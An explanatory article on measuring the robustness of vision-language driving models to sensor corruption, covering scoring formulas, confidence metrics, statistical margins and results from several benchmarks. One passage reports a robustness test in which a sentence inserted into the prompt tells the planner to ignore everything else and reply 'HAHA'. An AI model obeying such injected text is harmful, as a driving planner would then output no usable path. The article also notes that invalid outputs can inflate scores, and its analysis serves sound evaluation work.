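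Because a VLM writes its path as text, the output sometimes isn't a usable path. These invalid outputs have no L2 error and no collisions, so a planner can improve its averages by failing to answer the hardest scenes. RoboDriveBench addresses this with two measures, mean corruption L2 (MCL2) and mean corruption collision (MCC), which include a penalty:

$$\mathrm{MCL2} = \frac{L2_{\text{corrupted}}}{L2_{\text{clean}}}\left(1+\frac{N_{\text{invalid}}}{N}\right)$$

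$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{\mathrm{Col}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Col}_{\text{clean}}}\left(1+\frac{N_{\text{invalid}}}{N}\right)$$

Here Col is the average collision rate, $N_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid outputs and $N$ is the number of samples. In hard snow, DriveVLM produced 11 invalid outputs in 5,689 samples, so

$$\mathrm{MCL2} = \frac{0.92}{0.69}\left(1+\frac{11}{5689}\right) = 1.333 \times 1.002 \approx 1.34$$

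or 134 percent. The penalty adds only 0.2 percent to the ratio.

A small penalty is appropriate with so few invalid outputs, but it stays small when they are common, because the factor in brackets would only approach 2 even if nearly every output were invalid. In one of RoboDriveBench's tests, an attacker inserts a sentence into the prompt telling the planner to ignore everything else and reply "HAHA". The multi-sensor version of the RoboDriveVLM planner then gave 2,916 invalid outputs, so it had no path for 51 percent of the samples. Its MCL2 was 151 percent and its MCC was 101 percent. Taken alone, that MCC would suggest that the attack made almost no difference to safety. DriveVLM's MCC under the same attack was 83 percent, as if the attack had made it safer. According to the paper, such low values can arise because the worst cases drop out of the averages.

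The number of invalid outputs is more informative when reported separately than when multiplied into the score. A builder could also decide what the vehicle does when it receives no path, such as making an emergency stop, and score that response.

### Drops, ratios and curves

Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy on clean scenes and $A_s$ its accuracy at severity level $s$. The absolute drop is $A_0 - A_s$, and the ratio to clean is $A_s/A_0$. For error metrics, where lower is better, the corresponding figures are the increase in error from clean to corrupted scenes and the ratio of corrupted to clean error.

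Dividing a model's error in degraded conditions by its clean error can make a weaker model look more robust. If two planners have clean errors of 0.4 and 1.0 meters and darkness adds 0.2 meters to each, their ratios are 150 and 120 percent. The worse planner appears more robust because the same increase is smaller relative to its clean error.

RoboDriveBench's results in darkness, averaged over its three levels, include similar cases. OpenEMMA is another VLM-based planner, and UniAD is a planner without a language model.

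| Planner and measure | Clean | Dark | Change | Ratio with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA, L2 error | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | +0.14 m | 115% |
| RoboDriveVLM (cameras only), L2 error | 0.43 m | 0.65 m | +0.22 m | 153% |
| OpenEMMA, collision rate | 0.58% | 0.55% | −0.03 points | 96% |
| UniAD, collision rate | 0.13% | 0.35% | +0.22 points | 269% |

In both comparisons, OpenEMMA has the better ratio but the worse result in darkness. Its path error is larger on clean images than RoboDriveVLM's is in darkness. The absolute change also favors OpenEMMA, so replacing the ratio with a difference wouldn't solve the problem. The paper explains that OpenEMMA's MCC stays below 100 percent because its clean collision rate is already high, but it also treats the lower ratios of VLM-based planners as confirmation of their safety under sensor corruption. The collision rates give that claim some support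 in snow and motion blur, where UniAD collided more often than OpenEMMA, but not in darkness. A table of robustness results should include the score on the perturbed scenes.

The choice of questions can also affect the drop in score. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, to make sure a single image contained enough evidence. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and GPT-4o could lose those points on a perturbed copy even if the perturbation made the question no harder. A model that was not used to select the questions wouldn't have this disadvantage.

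Two other summaries use the whole set of levels. The worst case is the lowest score at any level or for any type of perturbation. The area under the severity curve is the average height of a line drawn through the scores from clean to most severe. With $S$ evenly spaced levels, it is

$$\mathrm{Area} = \frac{1}{S}\left(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+\dots+A_{S-1}+\frac{A_S}{2}\right)$$

The invented accuracies below, in percent, show how these summaries can disagree.

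| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 80 |
| Fog, 600 m | 78 | 72 |
| Fog, 300 m | 74 | 66 |
| Fog, 150 m | 40 | 60 |
| Worst case | 40 | 60 |
| Area, levels evenly spaced | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| Area, levels spaced by fog density $\beta$ | 67.3 | 67.8 |

Model A has the larger area under the curve if the levels are evenly spaced. If they are spaced by fog density $\beta$, model B has the larger area, because the step from 300 to 150 meters of visibility raises $\beta$ as much as the first two steps combined and so takes up half the width of the curve. Neither area shows that A's accuracy collapses in the densest fog.

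A model's lowest score across the corruptions can reveal a collapse under one of them, but chance also lowers that score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent under each of 15 corruptions, and a benchmark builder tests each one with a separate set of 200 questions. The lowest of the 15 measured scores will average about 44 percent through chance alone. Retesting the lowest-scoring corruption with new questions would show whether the weakness is real.

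### When the answer should change

Some benchmarks measure invariance, the share of perturbed scenes for which a model gives the same answer as it gave for the clean scene. This measure suits "How many cars are there?" better than "Should the driver slow down?", because fog can change the right answer to the second question.

For example, the rule might be that a car should slow down if it can't stop within the visible distance. A car going 120 km/h on an open road needs 161 meters to stop, so the right answer to whether it should slow down is no in clear air and in fog with 600 or 300 meters of visibility, and yes in fog with 150 meters.

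| Model's answers (clear, 600 m, 300 m, 150 m) | Invariance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no, no | 100% | 75% |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 100% | 25% |
| no, no, no, yes | 67% | 100% |

The only model that answers correctly every time has the lowest invariance. Adding counting questions to the same score would hide the problem, because a model could offset its failure to slow down by counting consistently.

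A builder can instead report two rates: how often the model is right both times on pairs where the answer should stay the same, and how often it is right both times on pairs where the answer should change. The model that always says no passes both of its no-change pairs and fails the pair that requires a change.

MCL2 has a similar flaw, because L2 error penalizes any departure from the path recorded on a clear day, whether the departure is a sensible reaction to snow or a mistake the snow caused.

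### Scoring confidence

A driving system could hand over control or slow down when its model is unsure, but only if low confidence actually accompanies wrong answers. Suppose a model gives five answers with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help separate right from wrong answers.

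Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. A program groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The two most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.15. The other three have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.27. The ECE is $\frac{2}{5}(0.15)+\frac{3}{5}(0.27) \approx 0.22$. This value depends on how the answers are grouped.

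The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is $(0.01+0.04+0.49+0.16+0.25)/5 = 0.19$. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

A model that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.25, which is what any model gets by always reporting 0.5, whatever its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues tested five models on DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests. With or without corruption, all five had a worse Brier score than they would have had by always reporting 0.5. The best score was 0.265.

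On NuScenes-QA-mini, which includes questions about counting and identifying objects, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and raised its ECE from 49.5 to 63.4 percent. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so its confidence did not fall with its accuracy but stayed at about 92 percent on clean images and 93 percent in glare.

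AUROC can also fall while the other measures improve. For DriveFusionQA-4B on the same questions, glare slightly improved accuracy and ECE, but AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9 percent. Mammen and colleagues compute AUROC from a separate uncertainty score that reflects how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer, so their AUROC and ECE don't evaluate exactly the same signal.

### How much of a difference is chance?

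A benchmark samples a limited number of questions, so its scores would vary if the builder drew others. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the 95 percent margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50 percent, this is 3 points with 1,000 questions, 7 points with 200 and 14 points with 50.

On the 1,000 DrivingVQA questions that Mammen and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8 percent with clean images, 56.4 percent in glare and 55.3 percent in fog. Such small differences could easily be chance. On Open Spatial Reasoning, which has only 50 questions, its score rose from 42 percent to 50 percent in glare, a gain of four questions. Mammen and colleagues warn that results on this set are particularly noisy. The 12.6-point drop in glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, which has 1,117 questions, is much too large to dismiss as chance.

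These margins apply to a single score. A comparison between clean and perturbed images can be more precise if it uses the same questions for both, because an easy question is then easy in both tests and its difficulty cancels out. Only the questions on which the result changes affect the difference. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its 95 percent margin is

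$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers 560 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean images and 530 in fog, with $b = 50$ answers changing from right to wrong and $c = 20$ from wrong to right. The drop is 3 points with a margin of 1.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two conditions used different questions, the margin would be 4.4 points and the same drop would be weak evidence that fog lowers accuracy. Pairing helps less if many answers change in both directions. With $b = 250$ and $c = 220$, the drop is again 3 points, but the margin is 4.2. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the result for every question, since readers can't calculate $b$ and $c$ from the two accuracy totals.

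All these formulas assume independent questions, and frames from one drive are not independent. They show the same street, the same weather and often the same truck, so a model that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. If each drive contributes $m$ frames and the results for two frames from the same drive have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

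$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. RoboDriveBench has 5,689 frames from 250 driving scenarios, or about 23 per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 480 independent frames. For an accuracy near 50 percent, the margin would be 4.5 points instead of 1.3. DriveBench has 20,498 question-answer pairs but only 200 keyframes, so its margins are also wider than the number of questions suggests.

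A benchmark builder can estimate a margin for the difference between clean and perturbed scores by resampling whole drives. A program draws drives at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, and then computes the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives the margin. This method accounts for both the pairing of clean and perturbed scores and the similarity between frames from the same drive.

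## Do the models answer from the image?

A steady score in fog can come from good vision or from guessing, and a text-only baseline helps to show which.

Xie and colleagues' DriveBench includes fully black images alongside clean images and images with 15 types of corruption. They tested GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose VLMs, and two models fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins. All twelve date from before 2025, so the results don't describe today's strongest models.

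The main results come from only 1,261 of the 20,498 question-answer pairs: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behavior. The models answered these 1,261 questions in every setting. The other 19,237 pairs mention a corruption or ask about one. The prediction scores are much less certain than the planning scores because there are so few prediction questions.

A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded each answer from 0 to 100 using a rubric for the task.

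| | Clean | Corrupted (average of 15) | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perception | 35.37 | 35.25 | 36.48 |
| GPT-4o, prediction | 51.30 | 49.94 | 49.05 |
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.75 | 75.36 | 73.21 |
| GPT-4o, behavior | 45.40 | 44.33 | 50.03 |
| People, perception | 47.67 | 38.32 | not tested |
| People, behavior | 69.51 | 54.09 | not tested |

GPT-4o lost less than half a point on planning when the images were corrupted, and only 2.5 points when it had no image. People did clearly worse with corrupted images. Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs often answer from general knowledge or from cues in the question. The scores they published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, are the same as those in their first version of January 2025.

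The human scores are the least reliable in the table. They come from only 15 keyframes, and the participants chose an option without writing an explanation, which lowered their scores under the rubric. Their perception scores for the 15 separate corruptions average 32.4, below the 38.32 in the summary, so the drop may be larger than reported.

### Two reactions to a black image

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a judge or the quality of an explanation. The perception questions ask whether an object, usually a vehicle, is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The "frames lost" corruption randomly replaces some of the images with black ones.

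| Perception accuracy (%) | Clean | Dark | Frames lost | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |

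GPT-4o answered 118 of the 200 questions correctly with the clean image and 119 with a black one, but Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 120 to 47.

Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy may drop sharply on black pictures because the model notices that the image is missing and refuses to answer. Picking one of three options at random gets about 33 percent right, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below that, so it probably refused to choose in many cases. Refusing is the right response to a black picture, but it lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. The drop may therefore not show that the model sees well when it has an image, or that it relies on the image while GPT-4o doesn't.

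The written prediction answers follow a similar pattern. Without an image, Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell from 49.35 to 5.57 and DriveLM's from 44.33 to 4.70. Even a bad guess would normally earn a few points for clarity and grammar, so scores this low suggest that these two models wrote almost nothing the judge could credit. InternVL2's score rose slightly, from 45.52 to 48.89, so it evidently kept making predictions without the image.

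Removing the image can also affect the same model differently depending on the task. On the behavior questions, which concern the car's own next movement, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 36.5 percent without the image and 23.0 percent with it.

The models' accuracy on clean images was also too low for corruption to reduce it much. In Xie and colleagues' detailed results, both versions of LLaVA-1.5 score exactly 50 percent on perception in every setting, apparently because they always answer "going ahead." If so, that answer is correct for half of the questions, and the best clean score in the table, 60 percent, is only 10 points above what a model gets by always giving it.

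GPT-4o's score had even less room to fall on the behavior questions, which have four options. It got 25.5 percent right with clean images, about what random guessing would give, so its 24.0 percent with black images is not evidence of robustness.

People's accuracy fell much further, from 14 of 15 perception questions correct with clean images to 5 of 15 in fog. That is lower than LLaVA-1.5, which scored 50 percent in the same fog without using the image. With only 15 questions, the margin of error is about 24 points, so the exact figure means little, but the result shows how a person trying to make out a foggy image can score lower than a model that doesn't use the image.

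GPT-4o scored higher than people on dark images, but it scored 59.5 percent with no image at all, so its 63.5 percent on dark images can be explained without assuming that it detected details people miss. Models might conceivably detect such details, because a program can amplify faint differences in an image that looks uniformly black on a screen.

### Why the missing image costs so little

Xie and colleagues offer three explanations, the first of which is unbalanced data. They took their questions from DriveLM, a set of questions about nuScenes scenes that shares its name with the fine-tuned model. The 78.6 percent share of "going straight" answers mentioned earlier comes from that set. DriveBench is more balanced, but models trained on unbalanced data like DriveLM's can still learn to give the most common answer. And if "going ahead" is still right for half of the perception questions,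 the rebalancing only reduced the imbalance.

The questions also include the object's position, which can help a model guess the answer without the image. A typical question asks about the object at pixel position (480, 520) in the front camera. An object near the center of that view is probably a vehicle in the same lane, and most of those are going ahead. Xie and colleagues plotted the answers that Qwen2-VL-7B gave without images and found that they varied with the camera and position in the question. As one remedy, they tried drawing a box around the object in the image and leaving the coordinates out of the text.

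The judge rewards plausible explanations whether or not they match the image. It works from text and can check an explanation only against a short description of the important objects. In one example from Xie and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-72B was given a photograph and then a black image. Both times it correctly said that a car was going ahead and received 75 points. With the black image, it explained that the object showed no visible signs of turning or stopping.

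In a worse example, the question concerned a motorcycle, and the right action was to keep going at the same speed. With the photograph, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping and got 43 points. Without the photograph, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and got 77. Both recommendations were wrong, but the judge gave the answer without the photograph 30 of the 40 points for the accuracy of the action and gave the answer with it only 10.

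GPT-4o's highest planning score in the experiment, 84.08, came when black frames replaced the camera images. The judge's lenient scoring may also explain this result, since general advice to slow down and watch for pedestrians suits almost any street. The judge scores more strictly when it has more context. One answer fell from 86 points to 65 when the judge also received the question, and to 60 when a description of the object was added.

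Word-overlap scores are no more reliable. On planning questions, the fine-tuned DriveLM model scored 53 on ROUGE-L with clean images and 47 with black ones. GPT-4o scored under 7 with clean images because its longer answers didn't resemble the reference texts. The DriveLM model had learned the answer format from the DriveLM question set, and it may even have seen the test questions, since Xie and colleagues drew their 200 keyframes from the training part of that set.

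### The effect of choosing questions with GPT-4o

The selection of questions makes all of these results harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could answer, and they removed ones that depended on several frames, a faint turn signal or a partly hidden vehicle.

As explained earlier, favoring questions that GPT-4o answered correctly can exaggerate its losses under corruption, but that can't have produced a flat result. It also favors questions whose answers can be guessed from the text, because GPT-4o is more likely to get those right, and this could have produced a flat result. The turning vehicles that Xie and colleagues removed are exactly the ones where "going ahead" is wrong and looking carefully at the image would have helped.

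The filter was evidently loose, because GPT-4o still got 41 percent of the perception questions and three-quarters of the behavior questions wrong. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept some questions that it got wrong but people could answer. To measure visual grounding, a benchmark builder could instead keep the questions that people answer correctly from the picture and remove those that several models answer correctly without it.

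### Do models notice that the picture is bad?

A model that guesses in fog would be less dangerous if it reported that it couldn't see. Xie and colleagues found that models rarely reported such problems unless the question mentioned them. When water drops covered the lens, most of the answers they examined mentioned traffic lights and pedestrians that weren't visible in the images. GPT-4o sometimes did better. In one example, it recognized that the scene was dark, and in another, it listed only the objects still visible after some frames were lost.

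A model can also mistake a corruption for evidence about the scene. Given a scene with artificial motion blur, GPT-4o described its own vehicle as driving fast, and Xie and colleagues attribute this description to the blur. The answer happened to match the reference, and the judge gave it 100 points.

Naming the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day," usually lowered accuracy on perception questions. GPT-4o lost 9.0 points in fog, 13.0 in darkness and 14.3 under video compression. LLaVA-NeXT lost 19.6 points on average and 37 when water covered the lens. It also answered more often that the image was too poor to determine what the object was doing.

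Xie and colleagues take the 9-point drop in accuracy as a sign that the models are aware of the corruption. The models may instead be responding to the question's mention of it, without using the image. The study lacks a control in which the question mentions fog but the photograph is clear. If accuracy fell by the same 9 points there, the wording would explain the drop, and the drop would not be evidence that the models detect corruption.

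A more direct test asked the models to identify the corruption from a list of options.

| Corruption identified correctly (%) | Weather | Lens | Sensor | Motion | Transmission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6 | 15.5 | 24.1 | 79.8 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.8 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 44.8 | 52.1 |
| DriveLM | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

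LLaVA-1.5-13B identified motion blur in 80 percent of cases, yet it answered "going ahead" whatever the image looked like. If it did recognize the blur, this had no effect on its answers about traffic. But its very uneven scores could also mean that it tends to answer "motion blur" regardless of the image, which would give it a high score for that corruption and low scores for the others. Measuring how often each model reports a corruption in a clean image would help distinguish recognition from a habitual answer.

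Even imperfect recognition can be useful when a system asks the model to identify the corruption. In a further experiment, InternVL2 did this, and the system then ran a program trained to remove that type of corruption before passing the images to an object detector. For the detector BEVFormer, corruption lowered the nuScenes detection score from 51.7 to 30.6, and this procedure raised it to 35.4, recovering a little under a quarter of the loss. The procedure needs a separate program for each type of corruption, so it cannot help with types nobody anticipated.

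### Do answers change with the weather?

Black images test whether a model needs the picture at all, but not whether it reacts to the right things in the picture. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" They made one fog, one rain and one snow version of each of 24 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K, so the test isn't graded. They simulated the fog and rain with physical models and produced the snow with an image generator, which may also have altered other details.

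For questions about bad weather, they used these images along with real photographs of rain, fog, snow and night. Overall accuracy ranged from 60.1 percent for Moondream 2B to 78.3 percent for LLaVA-OneVision 8B. The totals hide very different habits:

| | Overall | When the right answer is yes | When the right answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
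| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy, but SmolVLM achieves it largely by answering "no". A model like this, if used to warn of hazards, would miss more than half of them.

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models rely on a link between the setting and the expected answer, since "yes" is usually right at night for questions about headlights or reduced speed. This explanation fits Moondream, which scored 80.2 percent at night and 36.6 percent on clear days. It fits SmolVLM less well, because SmolVLM tends to answer "no" yet scored 79.6 percent at night. SmolVLM probably did recognize that it was night, which is about the easiest condition to recognize in a photograph.

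Gangisetty and colleagues measured the response to weather by comparing each model's answers for the clear photograph and its altered copies. Their scene-change sensitivity is the percentage of pairs in which the answer changes. It was 13.4 percent for Moondream and 39.3 percent for PaliGemma, with an average of 29.2 percent. They consider this low and conclude that the models respond too little to meaningful changes in the scene.

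The measure can't support that conclusion by itself, because it counts every changed prediction, whether or not the right answer changes. Fog may change the answer to the headlights question, but it doesn't remove a traffic light from the street, and the benchmark includes both kinds of question. Suppose the right answer changes for 40 of 100 pairs:

| | Changes among the 40 that should change | Changes among the 60 that should not | Sensitivity |
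|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 40% |

Model A is perfect and model B is close to useless, but both have a sensitivity of 40 percent. Without knowing how many right answers change, a reader can't tell whether 29.2 percent is too low, about right or too high. Reporting the two separate rates described in the section on scoring would solve this problem. In the experiment, PaliGemma changed its answers the most but was 11.6 points less accurate overall than LLaVA-OneVision, which changed 32.6 percent. Moondream's 13.4 percent looks suspicious, since its low accuracy on clear days shows that it often recommends bad-weather precautions in good weather and so has few answers left to change when the weather worsens.

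When given blank images, the models often gave confident driving advice and at other times refused to answer. Their explanations tended to cite general safety rules or details they had made up, such as wet roads. DriveBench reported similar results with older models and different questions.

Some failures came from misreading the question, which can happen even when a model interprets the street scene correctly. When Gangisetty and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, the models gave a consistent answer 79 to 87 percent of the time. Negating the question reduced accuracy to between 37 and 52 percent for five of the six models. A model that overlooks the word "not" gives the same answer to both versions, so it is right on exactly one of them and its accuracies on the two add up to 100 percent. Moondream's add up to almost 97 percent, with 60.1 on the original questions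 and 36.6 on the negated ones. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, at 76.2 and 73.4 percent, clearly took the negation into account.

A model can also identify the objects in a scene but misjudge the danger. For junctions, Moondream answered 82.1 percent of perception questions correctly but only 34.0 percent of hazard questions. Testing with a blank image wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the model does use the picture.

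### When corruption does lower accuracy

Mammen and colleagues found that some image corruptions worsen models' performance when the questions require looking at the image, which would not happen if the models always ignored it.

On the object questions of NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B lost the most, falling 12.6 points to 29.5 percent. Gemma4-E4B fell from 38.0 to 29.8 percent, LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 44.5 to 37.2, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, from 50.0 to 45.1. The accuracy of DriveFusionQA-4B, a driving model, didn't fall. On the theory-test questions of DrivingVQA, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

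The same models and the same four corruption programs produced a clear loss on one dataset and almost none on the other, probably because the questions differ. Theory-test questions have two to four options, and some are about rules, which a model can answer without the image. It needs the image to count parked cars. A researcher who had used only DrivingVQA might have concluded that Qwen3.5-9B was robust to glare.

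Mammen and colleagues conclude that models can still make some use of degraded images. They base this on the AUROC of the image-based uncertainty score described earlier. On NuScenes-QA-mini, the score still separated right from wrong answers better than chance under several corruptions, though it became less informative. In glare, AUROC fell from 67.0 to 60.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7 to 52.1 percent for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the latter close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Alpamayo's AUROC instead rose from 51.7 to 55.2 percent.

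The loss of accuracy is more direct evidence that the models use the image. Glare lowers Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.6 points, so the clean image was contributing at least that much. Mammen and colleagues didn't test a blank image, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 29.5 percent comes from the image. A blank-image score of 28 percent would mean that glare removed nearly all the benefit of the image, while a score of 10 percent would mean that most of the benefit remained.

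They also tried to improve the models' use of the image with Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which requires no further training. VEA uses a model's own attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the input affect the answer, to find and emphasize relevant regions of the picture. With VEA, Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.4 points in glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, over two-fifths of what it had lost, while its score on clean images hardly changed. VEA adds no new information to the picture, so the model had apparently failed to use some evidence that was still visible in the glare.

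Higher scores don't always come from better perception, though. On DrivingVQA, VEA raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 points with clean images but made the model's confidence less reliable. Mammen and colleagues also allowed answers of up to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) in the DrivingVQA runs with VEA, but only 128 in the runs without it. Accuracy may have risen because the model had more room to explain its reasoning and still finish its answer. Repeating the baseline with the 512-token limit would show whether the extra length explains the gain.

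Extra text about the scene could make it even harder to tell whether a model uses the image. If a developer adds the recorded list of nearby objects to the prompt, a model can answer many questions about them even when the image is black. Such a list may help the whole system, and on a real car it could come from LiDAR or radar. But a high score in fog would then mostly reflect the quality of the list, and human annotators working from clear recordings make better lists than any a car will have in fog.

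### What a flat curve can mean

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on clean images and 60 percent at every level of fog. Its accuracy on blank images shows how much the picture was contributing in the first place. Let $A_b$ be the accuracy without the picture, with $A_0$ and $A_s$ again the accuracies on clean images and at severity level $s$. The share of the picture's contribution that survives is

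$$R_s = \frac{A_s - A_b}{A_0 - A_b}$$

For a model that scores 80 percent on clean images, 65 percent in fog and 50 percent on blank images, $R_s$ is 15/30, or one half. In fog, the model keeps 81 percent of its clean score but only half of the 30 points it gained from seeing the image. For GPT-4o on DriveBench's perception questions, the denominator is −0.5 points, which means that clean images gave it no measurable advantage. $R_s$ is therefore meaningless in this case, and no result under corruption could show how well GPT-4o sees in fog.

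Refusals distort the formula by lowering the blank-image score. Phi-3 scores 17.5 percent on black images and 54.5 percent on clean ones, so the formula attributes 37 points to the clean images, yet always answering "going ahead" would score only 4.5 points below Phi-3's clean result. A fairer value for $A_b$ is the higher of the blank-image score and the score of the best constant answer.

Nearly equal totals don't prove that a model ignores the image. GPT-4o answered 118 of 200 questions correctly with the clean image and 119 with the black one, but the number it got right both times could be anywhere from 37 to 118. If the overlap is near 118, the image hardly mattered. If it is near 37, the image changed most of the answers and did as much harm as good, which would mean the model used the image but interpreted it badly. Only the results for each question can distinguish these cases, and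 the same is true of a curve that stays flat from light fog to dense fog.

Accuracy that stays flat as corruption increases is good evidence of robustness if the correct answers are the same at every level, if accuracy is well above what the model scores with a blank image and what the best constant answer would score, and if people can still find enough evidence in the corrupted images to answer. If people can't, a model that still scores high is more likely to be using a shortcut than to have made out the scene.

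A black image is easy to recognize, so some models will refuse to answer questions about it but still guess in dense fog. Benchmark builders could add a photograph of a different street as a second control. It looks normal and gives the model no reason to refuse, but it contains no evidence about the street in the question. If a model scores as high with the wrong photograph as in dense fog, it is getting nothing useful from the foggy image.

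## Does performance fall as severity rises?

Graded benchmarks assume that scores are monotonic, so that for any one perturbation a higher severity level is never easier than a lower one. With $A_s$ again the accuracy at level $s$, this means

$$A_0 \ge A_1 \ge A_2 \ge A_3$$

For an error, such as the distance from the recorded path, the signs point the other way. The condition allows flat stretches.

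Performance should be expected to fall as severity rises only if the perturbation hides evidence the model needs. *DistortBench* tests whether models can name the distortion itself, so stronger distortions should be easier. Even on this task, the effect of severity differed between model families. The best of 18 models named 61.9 percent of the distortions correctly, compared with 60.2 percent for the average person.

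### Planned paths in snow and rain

RoboDriveBench contains 250 driving scenarios with 5,689 frames. It applies six sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur) at three levels (easy, middle and hard), so one planner produces 18 × 5,689 = 102,402 paths from corrupted sensor data. The benchmark also includes five corruptions of the text prompt, such as missing words and inserted commands.

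*RoboDriveVLM* compares seven planners. UniAD and VAD have no language model, and the paper gives only their averages over the three levels. The other five are DriveVLM, OpenEMMA and three versions of the RoboDriveVLM planner: one with cameras only, one with LiDAR and radar as well, and one with an additional adaptation step. All five use the same VLM, LLaVA-Interleave, fine-tuned on nuScenes.

On clean scenes, DriveVLM had a path error of 0.69 meters and a collision rate of 0.29 percent. Its results at each level were:

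| Corruption | Path error, easy / middle / hard (m) | Collision rate, easy / middle / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.54 |
| Brightness | 0.68 / 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.27 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Snow | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Fog | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Rain | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Motion blur | 0.69 / 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.28 / 0.43 / 0.45 |

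In snow, the path error rises at every level, as expected. In rain, it falls at every level while the collision rate rises from 0.44 to 0.48 percent, so heavier rain looks easier by one measure and harder by the other. Neither change is large. If the collision rates are shares of the 5,689 frames, the increase is about two frames.

Seven of the 30 path-error curves for the five VLM-based planners break the expected order, in which performance falls as severity rises. So do 13 of the 30 collision curves, including all six for OpenEMMA. Collisions are rare in these tests, so a few frames can reverse the order of two severity levels.

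### Mild changes that do more harm than heavy ones

VLM-RobustBench provides more evidence, though it uses general images rather than driving scenes. It covers 49 perturbation types and 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues drew 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are professional-level questions with ten options each in subjects from science to the humanities.

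The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures below are from the March 2026 version, which covers 11 open models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Its main comparisons use nine of these models.

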